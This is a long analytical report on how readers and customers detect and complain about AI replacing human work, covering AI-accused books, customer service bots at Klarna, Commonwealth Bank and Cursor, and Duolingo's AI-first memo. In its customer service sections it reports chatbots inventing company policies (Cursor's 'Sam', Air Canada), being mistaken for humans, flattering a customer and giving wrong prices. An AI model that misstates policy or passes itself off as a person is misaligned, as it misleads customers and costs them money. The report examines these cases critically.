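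Dibia collected the critical reviews that Amazon displays most prominently and added more one-star reviews, so these percentages don't measure the share of all readers who suspected AI. The sample leaves out readers who suspected AI but enjoyed the book, and those who stopped reading and wrote nothing.

The subject of a book seems to affect whether disappointed readers blame AI. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0 percent of those for books in the three AI categories also accused the book of being AI-written, compared with 4.4 percent of those for books in gardening, history and self-help. Books about AI may contain more AI-written text. Their readers may also be quicker to suspect AI when the prose is bland, while readers of a dull gardening guide may just blame the author.

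Dibia sorted the 36 real accusations by the main evidence each reviewer gave:

| Main evidence | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| None | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as AI-made pictures | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A departure from a known author's style | 1 |

Most of the reviewers therefore judged by the writing, and some of their clues were poor. Several treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the expert readers in Russell's experiment associated AI with nearly perfect grammar. Only seven of the 36 relied mainly on evidence about how the book was made. One said that a plant guide's author did not exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants, both claims another customer could check.

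One reviewer had read a famous gardening writer for years and thought her new handbook read "like a series of Google searches". Such long familiarity with an author is an advantage that the detection experiments left out. However, the review offers no way to tell AI writing from a human ghostwriter's.

### Isolated and corroborated suspicion

An accusation of AI use from one reviewer is *isolated suspicion*. Dibia calls it "ambient" and thinks "AI-generated" is becoming a general insult for formulaic writing. In *corroborated suspicion*, several reviewers separately accuse the same book and cite concrete evidence, such as chatbot answers pasted into the text or a biography of someone who cannot be found.

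Agreement among reviewers is not enough to show that AI wrote a book. Eight books had two or more flagged reviews, but for only four of them did reviewers also point to evidence of how the book was made. Four reviewers accused a study guide for a computer security exam of being AI-written, citing its style or poor writing, or giving no reason. Such guides follow a published list of exam topics and tend to be formulaic whoever writes them, so the same formula could easily have misled all four reviewers.

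Reviewers are less likely to agree by accident on a specific flaw than on a general complaint. Two people might both call a coloring book dull because they share a prejudice, but if both report a carrot with leaves growing out of its head, they have seen the same picture. Even if one reviewer got the idea from another, the next customer can check a specific accusation.

### An accused book with 4.1 stars

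*The ChatGPT Millionaire*, a self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT, received the most accusations. Nine of its 18 critical reviews in the sample said that AI had written it, and other customers had voted those reviews among the most helpful. The book still averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 reviews and was second on its bestseller list. Dibia makes no claim about whether AI wrote it, and people who buy such a guide may not object if the author used ChatGPT to write it.

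A shopper who looks only at the average rating will see a well-liked book. The accusations that AI wrote it appear only in the critical reviews, and Amazon's star rating doesn't distinguish them from complaints about a damaged parcel.

Dibia found no sign that accused books ranked lower. Their median position was 5.5, against 7.0 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seven of the 20 books that ranked in the top three of their categories had flagged reviews.

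One chart in the paper has the heading that suspicion "costs nothing", which is too strong. The sample includes only bestsellers, so a book that accusations had ruined would not be in it. Popular books also get more reviews of every kind, including accusations. The result shows that a book can stay on a bestseller list despite visible suspicion, but not how many books fell off one because of it.

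Reimers and Waldfogel note that users of Goodreads, a site for rating books, keep public lists of titles they consider AI slop. These lists may warn other readers, but nobody has to respond to them.

### *Shy Girl*

In March 2026, one such complaint did lead a publisher to withdraw a book, *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard in which a man holds a woman captive and forces her to live as his pet. Ballard had self-published it in February 2025. Early reviews were positive, and it received thousands of ratings on Goodreads, according to The Washington Times (2026).

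Accusations of AI use began almost at once. *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year* (McIlroy, 2026) dates the first ones to five or six months before 30 July 2025, when Hachette Book Group, one of the largest American publishers, announced that it would publish the novel. In the best-known Reddit post, a self-described book editor set out stylistic signs of AI. *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (Wall, 2026) dates that post to mid-2025, while other reports give January 2026.

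Hachette's British arm had bought the rights by June 2025 and released its edition in November, after its editors had worked through the text. McIlroy, a publishing consultant, later compared the British edition with the self-published one and found copy edits, an additional section and a bonus short story. Either the editors saw nothing suspicious, or their suspicions had no effect.

Professional reviewers could also be unimpressed without mentioning AI, and a publisher can survive that kind of criticism. Publishers Weekly (2026) recalls that its review opened by calling the novel "lackluster" and saying it offered little new on its subject.

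On 19 January 2026, a YouTube channel called frankie's shelf posted a video titled "i'm pretty sure this book is ai slop". It ran for two hours and forty minutes and detailed the book's repetitive phrasing and odd similes, counting 159 uses of the word "sharp". More than a million people had watched it by mid-March. Readers also wrote to Hachette, according to Particle.news' *Hachette Cancels U.S. Release of 'Shy Girl' and Pulls U.K. Sales*. Hachette kept selling the book in Britain and still planned to release it in the US in the spring.

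McIlroy heard about the accusations in early February from an employee of Pangram. He had trouble buying the British ebook from North America, so a friend in Austria sent him a copy. Pangram classified 78.4 percent of it as AI-generated, and two other detectors, GPTZero and Originality, supported the result. McIlroy then took the story to an editor he knew at the *New York Times*, which assigned it to the reporter Alexandra Alter. She first emailed him on 6 February and spent about five weeks on the story.

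The newspaper then showed Hachette its evidence. About a day later, on Thursday 19 March, Hachette canceled the American edition and withdrew the British one, which had sold around 1,800 copies. Somers (2026) reported the decision to the book trade the next morning in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*.

Ballard denies using AI herself. She told the *New York Times* that an acquaintance who edited the self-published version had used it. In a YouTube comment reproduced by the Daily Dot, she wrote that accusations had started after the same person worked on early versions of *Shy Girl* and on an earlier novella, which she has since withdrawn. Reddit users replied that she would surely have noticed and rejected such drastic changes, and that she never named the person.

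Her account is mostly about who used AI rather than whether anyone did. A detector cannot show who used it, because a manuscript that an editor ran entirely through a chatbot could get the same score as one the author generated from scratch. A dated copy of the manuscript from before the edit would be much better evidence. Wall notes that there is no final agreement on how the book was written.

### Why this complaint got through

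The publisher cancelled *Shy Girl* about a year after the first accusations, whereas the *Heat Index* reading list in Chicago led to an admission in two days. Anyone could look up the invented titles on that list, but the case against *Shy Girl* was based on its style.

Hachette finally acted once someone had turned the complaint into a figure, 78.4 percent, that a reporter could ask the company to explain. The number of complaints doesn't account for the decision, because the book was still on sale two months after a million people had the chance to watch the video. The reporter's involvement depended on personal contacts. An employee of a company that sells AI detection mentioned the book to a consultant who knew an editor at one of the world's most prominent newspapers. Readers had noticed the same thing a year earlier but had no such contacts.

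Hachette says it made the decision after a lengthy analysis. If so, the analysis must have begun before the *New York Times* got in touch, perhaps because of the video and readers' emails, and the newspaper only hastened the decision. But the decision came a day after the newspaper's inquiry, which makes it more likely that the inquiry was decisive. Even then, readers' posts were essential, because without them the Pangram employee would have had nothing to mention.

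Hachette also had reasons to act. Pajiba reports that it requires authors to submit original work and asks them to disclose AI use, so undisclosed use would break its rules. The American edition was not yet out, so cancelling it cost little. Publishers also worry about copyright. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out that American law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher that pays for exclusive rights to such a book may not get them.

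Amazon is in a different position from a publisher when customers say that AI wrote a self-published guide. It allows AI-generated books as long as the author reports them to the company, and customers can't see what the author reported. They could therefore prove that AI wrote a book without showing that the author broke a rule. Amazon also earns a commission on each sale, and no editor there has staked a professional reputation on the book.

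Other publishers have since acted in similar cases. Rowohlt, a German publisher, canceled its planned edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien in November 2026 over undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text. Publishers are now more likely than in early 2025 to listen to readers who suspect AI use, whether or not those readers are right.

### Authors who are wrongly accused

In 2024, an Amazon customer complained of AI-generated text in a book published in 2018. Dibia also found a 2025 review that compared the explanations in a 2019 machine learning textbook to text copied from ChatGPT. Neither book can contain text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Amazon displays the publication date on the same page as the reviews, so the reviewers either didn't look at it or didn't think about what it meant.

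These two cases give a rough idea of how often reviewers accuse human authors. Dibia's figures imply that 223 of the 863 critical reviews were of books published before 2023, and that two of those, or 0.9 percent, accused the book of being AI-written. Among the 640 reviews of newer books, 34 did, or 5.3 percent. If reviewers accused newer human-written books at the same 0.9 percent rate, up to about six of the 34 accusations would be false. The real number could well be higher, because some reviews of the older books predate ChatGPT and other reviewers presumably realized that an old book could not be AI-written. The estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on only two cases.

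How far to trust an accusation again depends on how common AI text is among the books being judged. Suppose an ordinary reader, who is right 59 percent of the time, judges the novels in Chakrabarty's sample, a fifth of which have substantial AI text. About one in four of that reader's accusations would be right. Among new Amazon ebooks in 2025, more than half of which contained some AI text, at least 59 percent would be right. Established publishers are the companies most likely to act on accusations, but AI-written books probably make up a far smaller share of their output, so accusations against their authors are more likely to be false.

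An author whose book came out after 2022 can't use its date to show that AI didn't write it. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry, had a two-book deal with Minotaur Books, reported at $2.4 million, after 14 publishers bid for his first crime novel. On 29 July 2026 his agents withdrew the manuscript. One of them, Marc Gerald, said the agency had asked Falade about AI while it was offering the book to publishers, and could no longer substantiate what he had told it. The agency also indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade says the story, characters and voice are his own, and that he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages from the book's development. SmarterArticles emphasizes that nobody has made a formal finding, so it remains disputed whether he was falsely accused.

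Records like Falade's can show that someone worked on a book for months and that its plot changed. They are weaker evidence of who wrote the sentences, because an author can save AI text in a dated draft. A complete editing history, which some word processors keep automatically, is harder to fake because it shows sentences appearing and changing as the author types. Messages to an editor with early drafts attached would also help, since the author can't alter the editor's copies.

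An author can't prove to a publisher that a book is free of AI text by showing that a detector rated it human. Dibia cites an experiment in which leading detectors flagged 97 percent of literary prose from a model that researchers had only prompted, but only 3 percent of the prose from a model they had trained further on one author's books. Because detectors can miss AI text in this way, some of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues counted as free of it may contain some.

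A judgment that AI wrote a text can also be wrong, and even a correct one may lead people to blame the wrong person. McIlroy, who supplied the detector results on *Shy Girl*, thinks publishers should use at least three detectors, remember that all three may be mistaken, and presume innocence. He argues that Hachette gave Ballard no chance to defend herself publicly and could have published the book with a clear notice about AI instead of withdrawing it. In her email to the *New York Times*, Ballard wrote that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

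McIlroy expects other authors to conclude that they should hide even trivial uses of AI, because admitting to a single AI-written sentence could cost them a contract. Coral Hart already advises authors to do so. Authors who follow that advice will make AI harder for publishers to find, so honest authors will face more suspicion.

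## Customer service moved from people to AI

A customer who writes to a company's support desk usually finds out soon whether the company has solved her problem. She can complain that a refund never arrived without having any opinion about AI, whereas *Shy Girl*'s critics had to base their case on the book's similes. If customers' complaints limit the replacement of people with AI anywhere, they should do so in customer service.

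Two features of customer service make complaints a weaker check on AI. First, an agent's answer is partly a credence good, because the customer usually has to take the agent's word for what a policy says or why a fee applies. Second, most complaints arrive at the support desk, so a bot placed there also receives the complaints about itself. Hirschman's "voice" is of little use to a customer who can complain only to the bot.

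### What customers object to

Complaints about AI service often mix objections that call for different remedies:

- "This is a machine." The customer dislikes dealing with AI, or dislikes having taken it for a person. Telling customers at the start removes the deception, though not the dislike.
- "This did not help." The answer was wrong or useless. Human agents give such answers too, so the complaint counts against AI only if AI gives more of them.
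- "I cannot reach a person." The customer may be content to let a bot handle simple requests but has one that it can't handle. To fix this, the company has to pay somebody.

China Daily's *Consumer complaints related to AI customer service grow nationwide* (2026) includes the case of a woman surnamed Wang, who was locked out of her home with her family, including a six-month-old baby, when her smart lock failed. The hotline gave her an AI robot and no way to reach a person, and after about 50 minutes she paid for a locksmith herself. In another case, a man surnamed Gong paid a deposit on a used car after an AI agent told him that the price included the transfer fee. A salesperson then asked him for another 1,000 yuan, about $148. Gong learned that the AI's answer was wrong, or at least disputed, only because a human employee later contradicted it.

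In other complaints, it is harder to tell whether the customer was dealing with AI. In June 2026, a Verizon customer posted on Reddit about a live chat in which the representative blamed her poor connection on an old service address. When she objected that someone else's equipment had failed on the same block, the representative called this "an excellent catch" and told her she was "100% right". She could see that the first explanation made no sense, but the idea that a machine had written it was a guess, though a reasonable one, based on the style. *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) treats the thread as a sign that Verizon has handed its live chat to AI, but a single thread is weak evidence, and a human agent who pasted in a chatbot's answer could have sent the same message.

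### Klarna's assistant and the 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in installments, made the best-known claims for AI customer service in a press release on 27 February 2024, which appears in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. Klarna said that in its first month, an assistant powered by OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven. Klarna expected a financial gain of $40 million, according to Fortune (2024).

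On the reported figures, the assistant matched human agents on customer satisfaction and beat them on speed and accuracy. The comparison is probably unfair, though, because a bot that passes difficult cases to people keeps the easy ones.

A bot can get a higher average rating than human agents even if customers with complex questions rate it much lower. Suppose customers rate the bot 4.5 out of 5 on simple questions and 3.0 on complex ones, and rate human agents 4.3 and 4.1. If nine in ten of the bot's chats are simple, it averages 4.35. If half of the human agents' chats are simple, they average 4.2.

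The figure of 700 agents is Klarna's conversion of chats into jobs, not a count of people it replaced. Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 gives almost 3,300 per agent in a month, or about 156 per working day. An agent working eight hours would have about three minutes for each, yet Klarna said conversations used to take eleven minutes. The gap may exist because agents handled several chats at once, the eleven minutes included waiting, or many of the assistant's conversations needed little work.

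Gergely Orosz, who writes about the technology industry, tried Klarna's AI assistant in 2024 and called it "underwhelming". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes his description of how it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to human support. He praised it for not making things up. He could have complained that it did not help, but he reached a person easily.

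### What Klarna reversed in 2025

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should always have a human to talk to if they want one. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) carries the interview, which describes a much smaller change than the headlines suggested. Klarna was testing an arrangement in which people work remotely and log in when they choose, and two agents had started. The company hoped that such workers would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" it already used through outside contractors.

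Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service, and its freeze on hiring employees stayed in place. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing staff who left, apart from the freelance agents, and called the company "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from 3,000 to about 2,500 within a year. Later accounts exaggerated the change. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote that Klarna had "rehired some of its human customer service staff", when it had taken on two new freelancers.

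The headline of IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* attributes the change to a "customer backlash", but the article explains it using the Bloomberg interview, in which Siemiatkowski did not mention complaints. Customers may well have complained, since every large lender gets complaints, but nothing he said connects them to the decision.

Internal measures of quality are a better candidate. Later that month, Siemiatkowski said that satisfaction depended on the task, as March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He said AI often handled basic requests, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people, but customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled agent. His remarks suggest that Klarna had looked at satisfaction scores separately for easy and hard problems, which its 2024 release had not done.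 Customers give these scores because the company asks for them, so the scores may include dissatisfied customers who would never write a complaint.

Outsourcing, rather than AI, may have caused some of the "lower quality". Klarna had saved money by outsourcing more of its operations as well as by adopting AI, and Siemiatkowski said that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates". The new freelancers were supposed to improve on those agents at least as much as on the AI assistant.

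Siemiatkowski also had commercial reasons to talk about human service. He justified the promise "from a brand perspective", and *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that he told a London audience in June 2025 that Klarna would use people to offer "VIP" service. In April, Klarna had paused a planned American stock market listing that it hoped would value it at more than $15 billion. Investors might welcome a company that was cheap to run and kept its customers happy, though Siemiatkowski did not give the listing as a reason. Most plausibly, satisfaction data showed that the AI handled complex problems less well, and Klarna saw a way to sell human help as a premium feature.

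The assistant's share of the work grew throughout. Klarna said it did the work of 800 agents in May 2025 and more than 853 in November, when Siemiatkowski told investors that it had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced another AI assistant, which shops and runs errands for customers through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's 2025 concession addressed the complaint "I cannot reach a person" without reducing the company's substitution of AI for human work.

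March adds a reason to expect smaller labor savings at other companies that copy Klarna. Siemiatkowski admitted that Klarna had not been particularly good at automated phone menus or FAQs. An AI assistant can save a great deal of human work when it replaces a poor help page, but a company with a good help page already saves much of that work.

### Commonwealth Bank and the calls that kept coming

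Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, reversed a decision to replace people with AI. In June 2025 it introduced an AI "voice bot" on its customer inquiry line. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bot asks callers what they need and passes them to the right specialist. In late July the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service roles and claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

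However, the workers' union, the Finance Sector Union, says in *WIN* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. When the bank would not be open about its call volumes, the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank abandoned the cuts on 21 August, after what *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes as a three-week review. The bank apologized and let the 45 workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other roles and leaving with a payout.

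The union has an interest in presenting the story as a victory over AI, but the bank confirmed the main point of the union's account. The bank said publicly only that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the *Australian Financial Review*, reports that the bank also conceded that calls had risen. According to the union, management admitted it had not properly considered that the increase would last for months.

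The bank's original case was weak even on its own figures. Its contact center was handling 50,000 phone calls a day, according to Microsoft, which supplies the bank's service software. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is less than 1 percent of that volume, and an ordinary change in demand could easily hide or reverse it. The drop also comes to only about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 roles, a light load for a call center worker. The bank and Microsoft may count calls differently, but the gap is large.

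Customers contributed to the reversal by calling, because each call made work that somebody had to do. They didn't need to know about the voice bot, complain about it or identify it as the cause of a problem, which customers often struggle to do elsewhere. The calls alone can't establish that the bot caused the increase, and nobody has shown that it did. People call banks for many reasons unrelated to how the bank answers.

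The customers' calls would probably not have been enough without the staff. A customer on hold knows how long she has waited but not whether the bank received more calls this month than last. The people answering the phones could see the overtime offers and the team leaders taking calls at the next desk, so they could say that the bank's claim was false. The union combined their accounts into one complaint and had the standing to take it further. The useful information came from inside the company, as it did in the case of Thy, the radio host.

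The Fair Work Commission seems to have mattered mainly because the bank would soon have had to defend its numbers there. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the bank gave way after the union brought its case. The next hearing was four days later, on 25 August. The 45 workers could take their suspicions to the Commission because Australian law limits when an employer can call a job redundant. Newspaper readers, radio listeners and most bank customers have no similar body to take a suspicion to.

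The reversal did not hold back the bank's use of AI for long. By 2026 its new service platform was handling more than two million conversations a month, according to Microsoft. The platform passes customers to a person when their language suggests they are vulnerable. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the bank was expected to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. AI is only part of the reason for such cuts, because Australian banks have also been moving work abroad. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee called in the heads of the four largest banks to answer questions, many of them about jobs. Its chair, Ed Husic, was worried about AI's effect on bank workers. The customer issues on the agenda were fees, scams and interest rates.

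### What "resolved" can hide

Microsoft says that about 84.6 percent of the bank's self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". Companies that automate service like such figures, which are directly relevant to whether a company can notice its own failures.

Suppose 100 customers message a bot. Seventy get what they need, 15 ask for a person and reach one, and 15 give up. A company that counts every conversation that stays with the bot as resolved will report a resolution rate of 85 percent, which includes the customers who gave up. If the company then makes it harder to reach a person, and ten of the 15 who used to get through give up instead, the reported rate rises to 95 percent even though the number of customers whose problems are solved falls from 85 to 75, assuming human agents solve every case they get.

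Microsoft's account doesn't explain how the bank counts people who give up, so the bank's figure may be better than this. Klarna's fall in repeat inquiries is a more demanding measure, because a customer with an unsolved problem often comes back. But she may return by another route, such as a phone call the company doesn't match to the chat, or decide the sum isn't worth a second attempt. Li Ya, a lawyer quoted by China Daily, proposes judging AI service by how many problems it solves, how smoothly it passes customers to people and how quickly it settles disputes. A company has to follow up with customers to learn how many problems were solved, because its chat records can't show this.

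### An invented policy at Cursor

Software developers use Cursor to write code with AI. On 14 April 2025, a developer noticed that logging in on one computer ended the session on another, a nuisance for people who switch between machines all day. The developer emailed support and quickly got a reply from "Sam", who said each subscription covered only one device and called this "a core security feature".

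Cursor had no such policy. Sam was an AI system and had made it up. The developer "did not suspect that Sam was not human", according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). Other users who read about the reply on Reddit apparently didn't suspect it either, and they took the reply for an official announcement. eWeek reports that some called the rule "asinine", and Fortune describes users canceling their subscriptions.

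Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then wrote on Reddit, "Hey! We have no such policy", and said the answer had come from a support bot. The story was in the technology press by Thursday (Creative Collaboration, *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar*, 2025). The affair had taken three days. Truell apologized, said the developer had received a refund, and promised to label AI replies to support emails.

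Users did not realize Sam was a machine until the company told them. They were professional programmers who used an AI product every day, yet a confident email signed with a human first name was enough to mislead them. This fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that heavy users of AI are no more likely than others to suspect that AI wrote a message. These programmers complained about a rule they disliked, and would have made the same complaint if a human employee had written the email.

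The complaint still worked because it contained a specific statement about the company's own policy, and someone who knew the policy could see at once that the statement was false. He was also the person best placed to attribute the statement to AI, and that attribution came last. The *Heat Index* case was similar because people could check whether the imaginary novels on its list existed. In both cases, people's ability to recognize AI mattered less than the presence of a definite claim in the AI's output.

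Cursor's customers also had advantages that most people lack. They gathered on two forums that the founders read, they could cancel a monthly subscription in a minute, and the invented rule affected many of them at once. If an electricity company's bot wrongly told one customer that her meter reading had arrived too late, she would have no other affected customers to compare notes with. An invented policy that pleased customers might also never be noticed, or be noticed only when someone tried to rely on it.

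That is roughly what happened at Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer a refund policy that did not exist. Ivanova recounts that the airline argued it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said, and lost. The customer noticed the contradiction because the airline refused him the money. But he faced the problem alone, so he needed a formal ruling to get the kind of redress that a few hundred annoyed programmers got through a Reddit post.

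Cursor's label identifies its support bot as a machine. It does not make the bot less likely to invent a policy, though a customer who sees it may think of asking a person before she cancels. The label would also have cost the company little. Luo and colleagues found that early disclosure sharply reduced a bot's sales in phone calls, but someone who writes to support has already bought the product and wants an answer from whoever can give one.

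### Nearly a million complaints

The cases that reach the press are unrepresentative because reporters choose them for being absurd. Consumer organizations receive the ordinary ones. The China Consumers Association handled 985,928 complaints in the first half of 2026, according to China Daily. Nearly 27 percent, or about 266,000, concerned after-sales service, more than any other subject. The association reported a notable increase in complaints about AI customer service and other general-purpose AI tools. People mainly complained about promises that AI agents made and companies did not keep, inaccurate or misleading answers, and being unable to reach a human.

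Total complaints had fallen by about 1 percent from a year earlier, so the rise in AI complaints was not simply part of a general rise, but its cause is less clear. Companies presumably used more AI in 2026 than in 2025, which would increase complaints about it even if the service got no worse. China Daily gives no figure for the AI complaints, and some people who complain about a useless hotline may not know or care whether AI runs it. A classifier at the association could easily file such a complaint under the faulty product that prompted the call.

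The complaints it describes are nearly all about bad answers and dead ends. Few people seem to have complained merely about talking to a machine, perhaps because they knew it was one, as nearly everyone did in the earlier experiment with an unlabeled bot. Customers appear to tolerate an obvious bot until it fails them, and then they object to the lack of a human.

Many of these people complained to an outside body because the company had left them nobody else to complain to. A man surnamed Zhou bought the wrong regional version of a game pack from a large gaming platform in Shenzhen. He got only automated replies that sent him from one mini program or service account to another, and could not reach anyone who could process a refund. The platform's records may show several completed chats. The complaint exists only because Zhou took the trouble to make it elsewhere, and customers with smaller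 losses presumably didn't bother.

The association held businesses responsible. It said that an AI system cannot be held legally responsible, but that its output is part of the company's service. Air Canada resisted this position. The association also urged companies to keep a clear and convenient route to a human agent. It advised consumers to confirm important details through official channels, such as a company's website or hotline, and not to rely on AI systems run by third parties. That advice is sensible for a general chatbot, but it would not have helped the Cursor developer or Wang, who were already using official channels, in Wang's case a robot.

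### Rules on reaching a person

Disclosure laws in Europe and the United States mostly require companies to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. Under the disclosure rule in the European Union's AI Act, a company that announces its chatbot in the first line has no duty to let the customer reach a person. Spain went further in December 2025, when it adopted a customer service law that stops large companies from relying on automated answers alone and entitles their customers to ask for a person.

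Customers can help enforce such a rule much more easily than listeners can help enforce the Australian rule on radio hosts. A listener has to suspect an undisclosed clone before she can complain about it. A customer who repeatedly asks for a person and gets only menus already knows that she hasn't reached one, so regulators who depend on complaints could reasonably expect to receive them.

A company can meet the requirement to provide a person and still make customers wait an hour for one, so a right of access means little without a limit on waiting time. It can also provide a person who can only repeat what the bot has said. Klarna's outsourced agents, who followed rigid templates by Siemiatkowski's description, would have satisfied a bare right to a human while giving little help to a customer with a complex problem.

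A company could also pass off a machine as the person. Cursor's customers believed that "Sam" was human, so if they had had a legal right to human service, they would have thought the company had honored it. Customers can enforce such a right only if companies must also disclose which of their agents are human. Disclosure matters more when voice bots and chat agents imitate people well, because customers who mistake a machine for a person will not complain about being denied one.

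## Duolingo: a backlash against an announcement

Duolingo's users heard about the company's use of AI from its chief executive, whereas Cursor's customers learned only at the end of their dispute that an AI system had written to them. Some Duolingo users promised to boycott the company.

Duolingo is an American language-learning app that is free to use with advertisements. About 9 percent of its monthly users paid for a subscription in mid-2025, according to Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q2 2025* (2025).

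### From the contractors to the memo

Duolingo had begun replacing people well before the protest. In January 2024 it confirmed that it had let go about 10 percent of its contractors, and a spokesperson said AI was part of the reason. The news first came out when a contractor wrote on Reddit that two members of a four-person team had lost their work and the other two would now check AI output.

On 28 April 2025, Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's co-founder and chief executive, told staff in a memo that the company would be "AI-first", and posted the memo on LinkedIn. He wrote that Duolingo would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle", and that a team could hire only if it could not automate more of its work (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He added that the company had recently replaced "a slow, manual content creation process" with one that used AI. Customer Experience Dive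 reports that he would rather accept "occasional small hits on quality" than move slowly. Two days later, Duolingo launched 148 courses that it had built with generative AI.

Users objected on TikTok and Instagram, where Duolingo's jokes about its owl mascot had won it millions of followers. In one video, a toy baby owl asked its mother for a cookie. *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes the top comment, "mama may I have real people running the company". Employees also objected, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Continuing to Hire’*.

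Von Ahn replied on LinkedIn on 22 May that he did not see AI "as replacing what our employees do" and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before. He now promised "the same or better level of quality". The post was about employees, whereas the memo had proposed replacing contractors, so the change was smaller than the 180-degree turn Ivanova describes. In August von Ahn said that Duolingo did not plan to lay off full-time staff and that the number of contractors would rise and fall with the company's needs, according to Fortune (2025). As with Klarna's return to hiring, headlines exaggerated the reversal.

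The company has since used far more AI. It published 1,800 course units (groups of lessons on some vocabulary and grammar) per quarter in 2024, 7,100 per quarter in 2025 and 20,500 in the first quarter of 2026. Duolingo credits the rise to AI tools in its *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026). It is also giving more subscribers Video Call, in which learners practice conversation with an AI character. *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Sanders, 2026) reports that von Ahn told investors in November that the company's cost per call had fallen from about 30 cents to less than one cent.

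### Lessons or jobs

The timing suggests that users were protesting against the announcement rather than the AI-made lessons. AI had been helping to write the courses for some time, and the memo had not changed the Spanish lesson that a user opened on 29 April.

The public had already learned of the same kind of substitution in January 2024, from news about Duolingo's contractors. Some users complained then too, about the lost jobs and the quality of AI translations, but Duolingo's daily users were still growing by 59 percent a year that spring. The 2024 news came from a contractor's post and a short statement from a spokesperson, while in 2025 people heard from a chief executive who seemed proud of the plan.

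Most of the protest that reporters and analysts described was about people losing work. The comment under the owl video was about who ran the company and didn't mention a bad lesson. Terra Higginson of Info-Tech Research Group told Customer Experience Dive that people fear what it means "when companies suggest that human work is easily replaceable", a fear someone can have without ever having used the app.

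Some long-time users did complain about quality, citing awkward translations and less nuanced lessons, mainly in the courses for smaller languages, according to IBTimes UK's *Duolingo Stock Soars 29% After Record Q2 Earnings*. It makes sense that the complaints came from long-time users, because the learners best able to catch mistakes are those who need the lessons least. Beginners can tell whether a lesson is fun but not whether a Welsh sentence sounds wrong to Welsh speakers, so for them a language course is largely a credence good.

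Even users who found mistakes could not easily tell whether AI had caused them, since Duolingo's courses contained odd sentences long before generative AI. Once the chief executive had written in the memo that the company would accept small hits on quality for the sake of AI, clumsy translations looked like the result, whether or not AI had produced them. So a rise in complaints about lessons after April 2025 would not prove that the lessons had become worse.

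Stephanie Liu, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought the protest was so strong because the memo had left customers out. She saw nothing in it about how AI would help anyone learn a language. Her criticism is a little unfair to von Ahn, who wrote that without AI it would take decades to bring the company's content to more learners, and that "we owe it to our learners" to do it soon. But he was promising more lessons, when existing users had not been asking for more and might reasonably have wanted better ones.

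Comment sections are a poor place to compare complaints about jobs with complaints about errors, because funny comments rise to the top and it is easier to joke about real people than about Welsh grammar. App store reviews from before and after 28 April would be better evidence. A researcher could sort them by whether they mention jobs, errors or neither, as Dibia did with book reviews, and check whether complaints about errors were already rising before the memo gave people something to blame for them.

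### Users, subscribers and revenue

| Quarter | Daily users | Growth on a year earlier | Paying subscribers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 46.6 million | 49% | 10.3 million | $230.7 million |
| April–June 2025 | 47.7 million | 40% | 10.9 million | $252.3 million |
| July–September 2025 | 50.5 million | 36% | 11.5 million | $271.7 million |
| October–December 2025 | 52.7 million | 30% | 12.2 million | about $283 million |
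| January–March 2026 | 56.5 million | 21% | 12.5 million | $292.0 million |
| April–June 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% | 12.7 million | $298.5 million |
| July–September 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% | – | $309 million |

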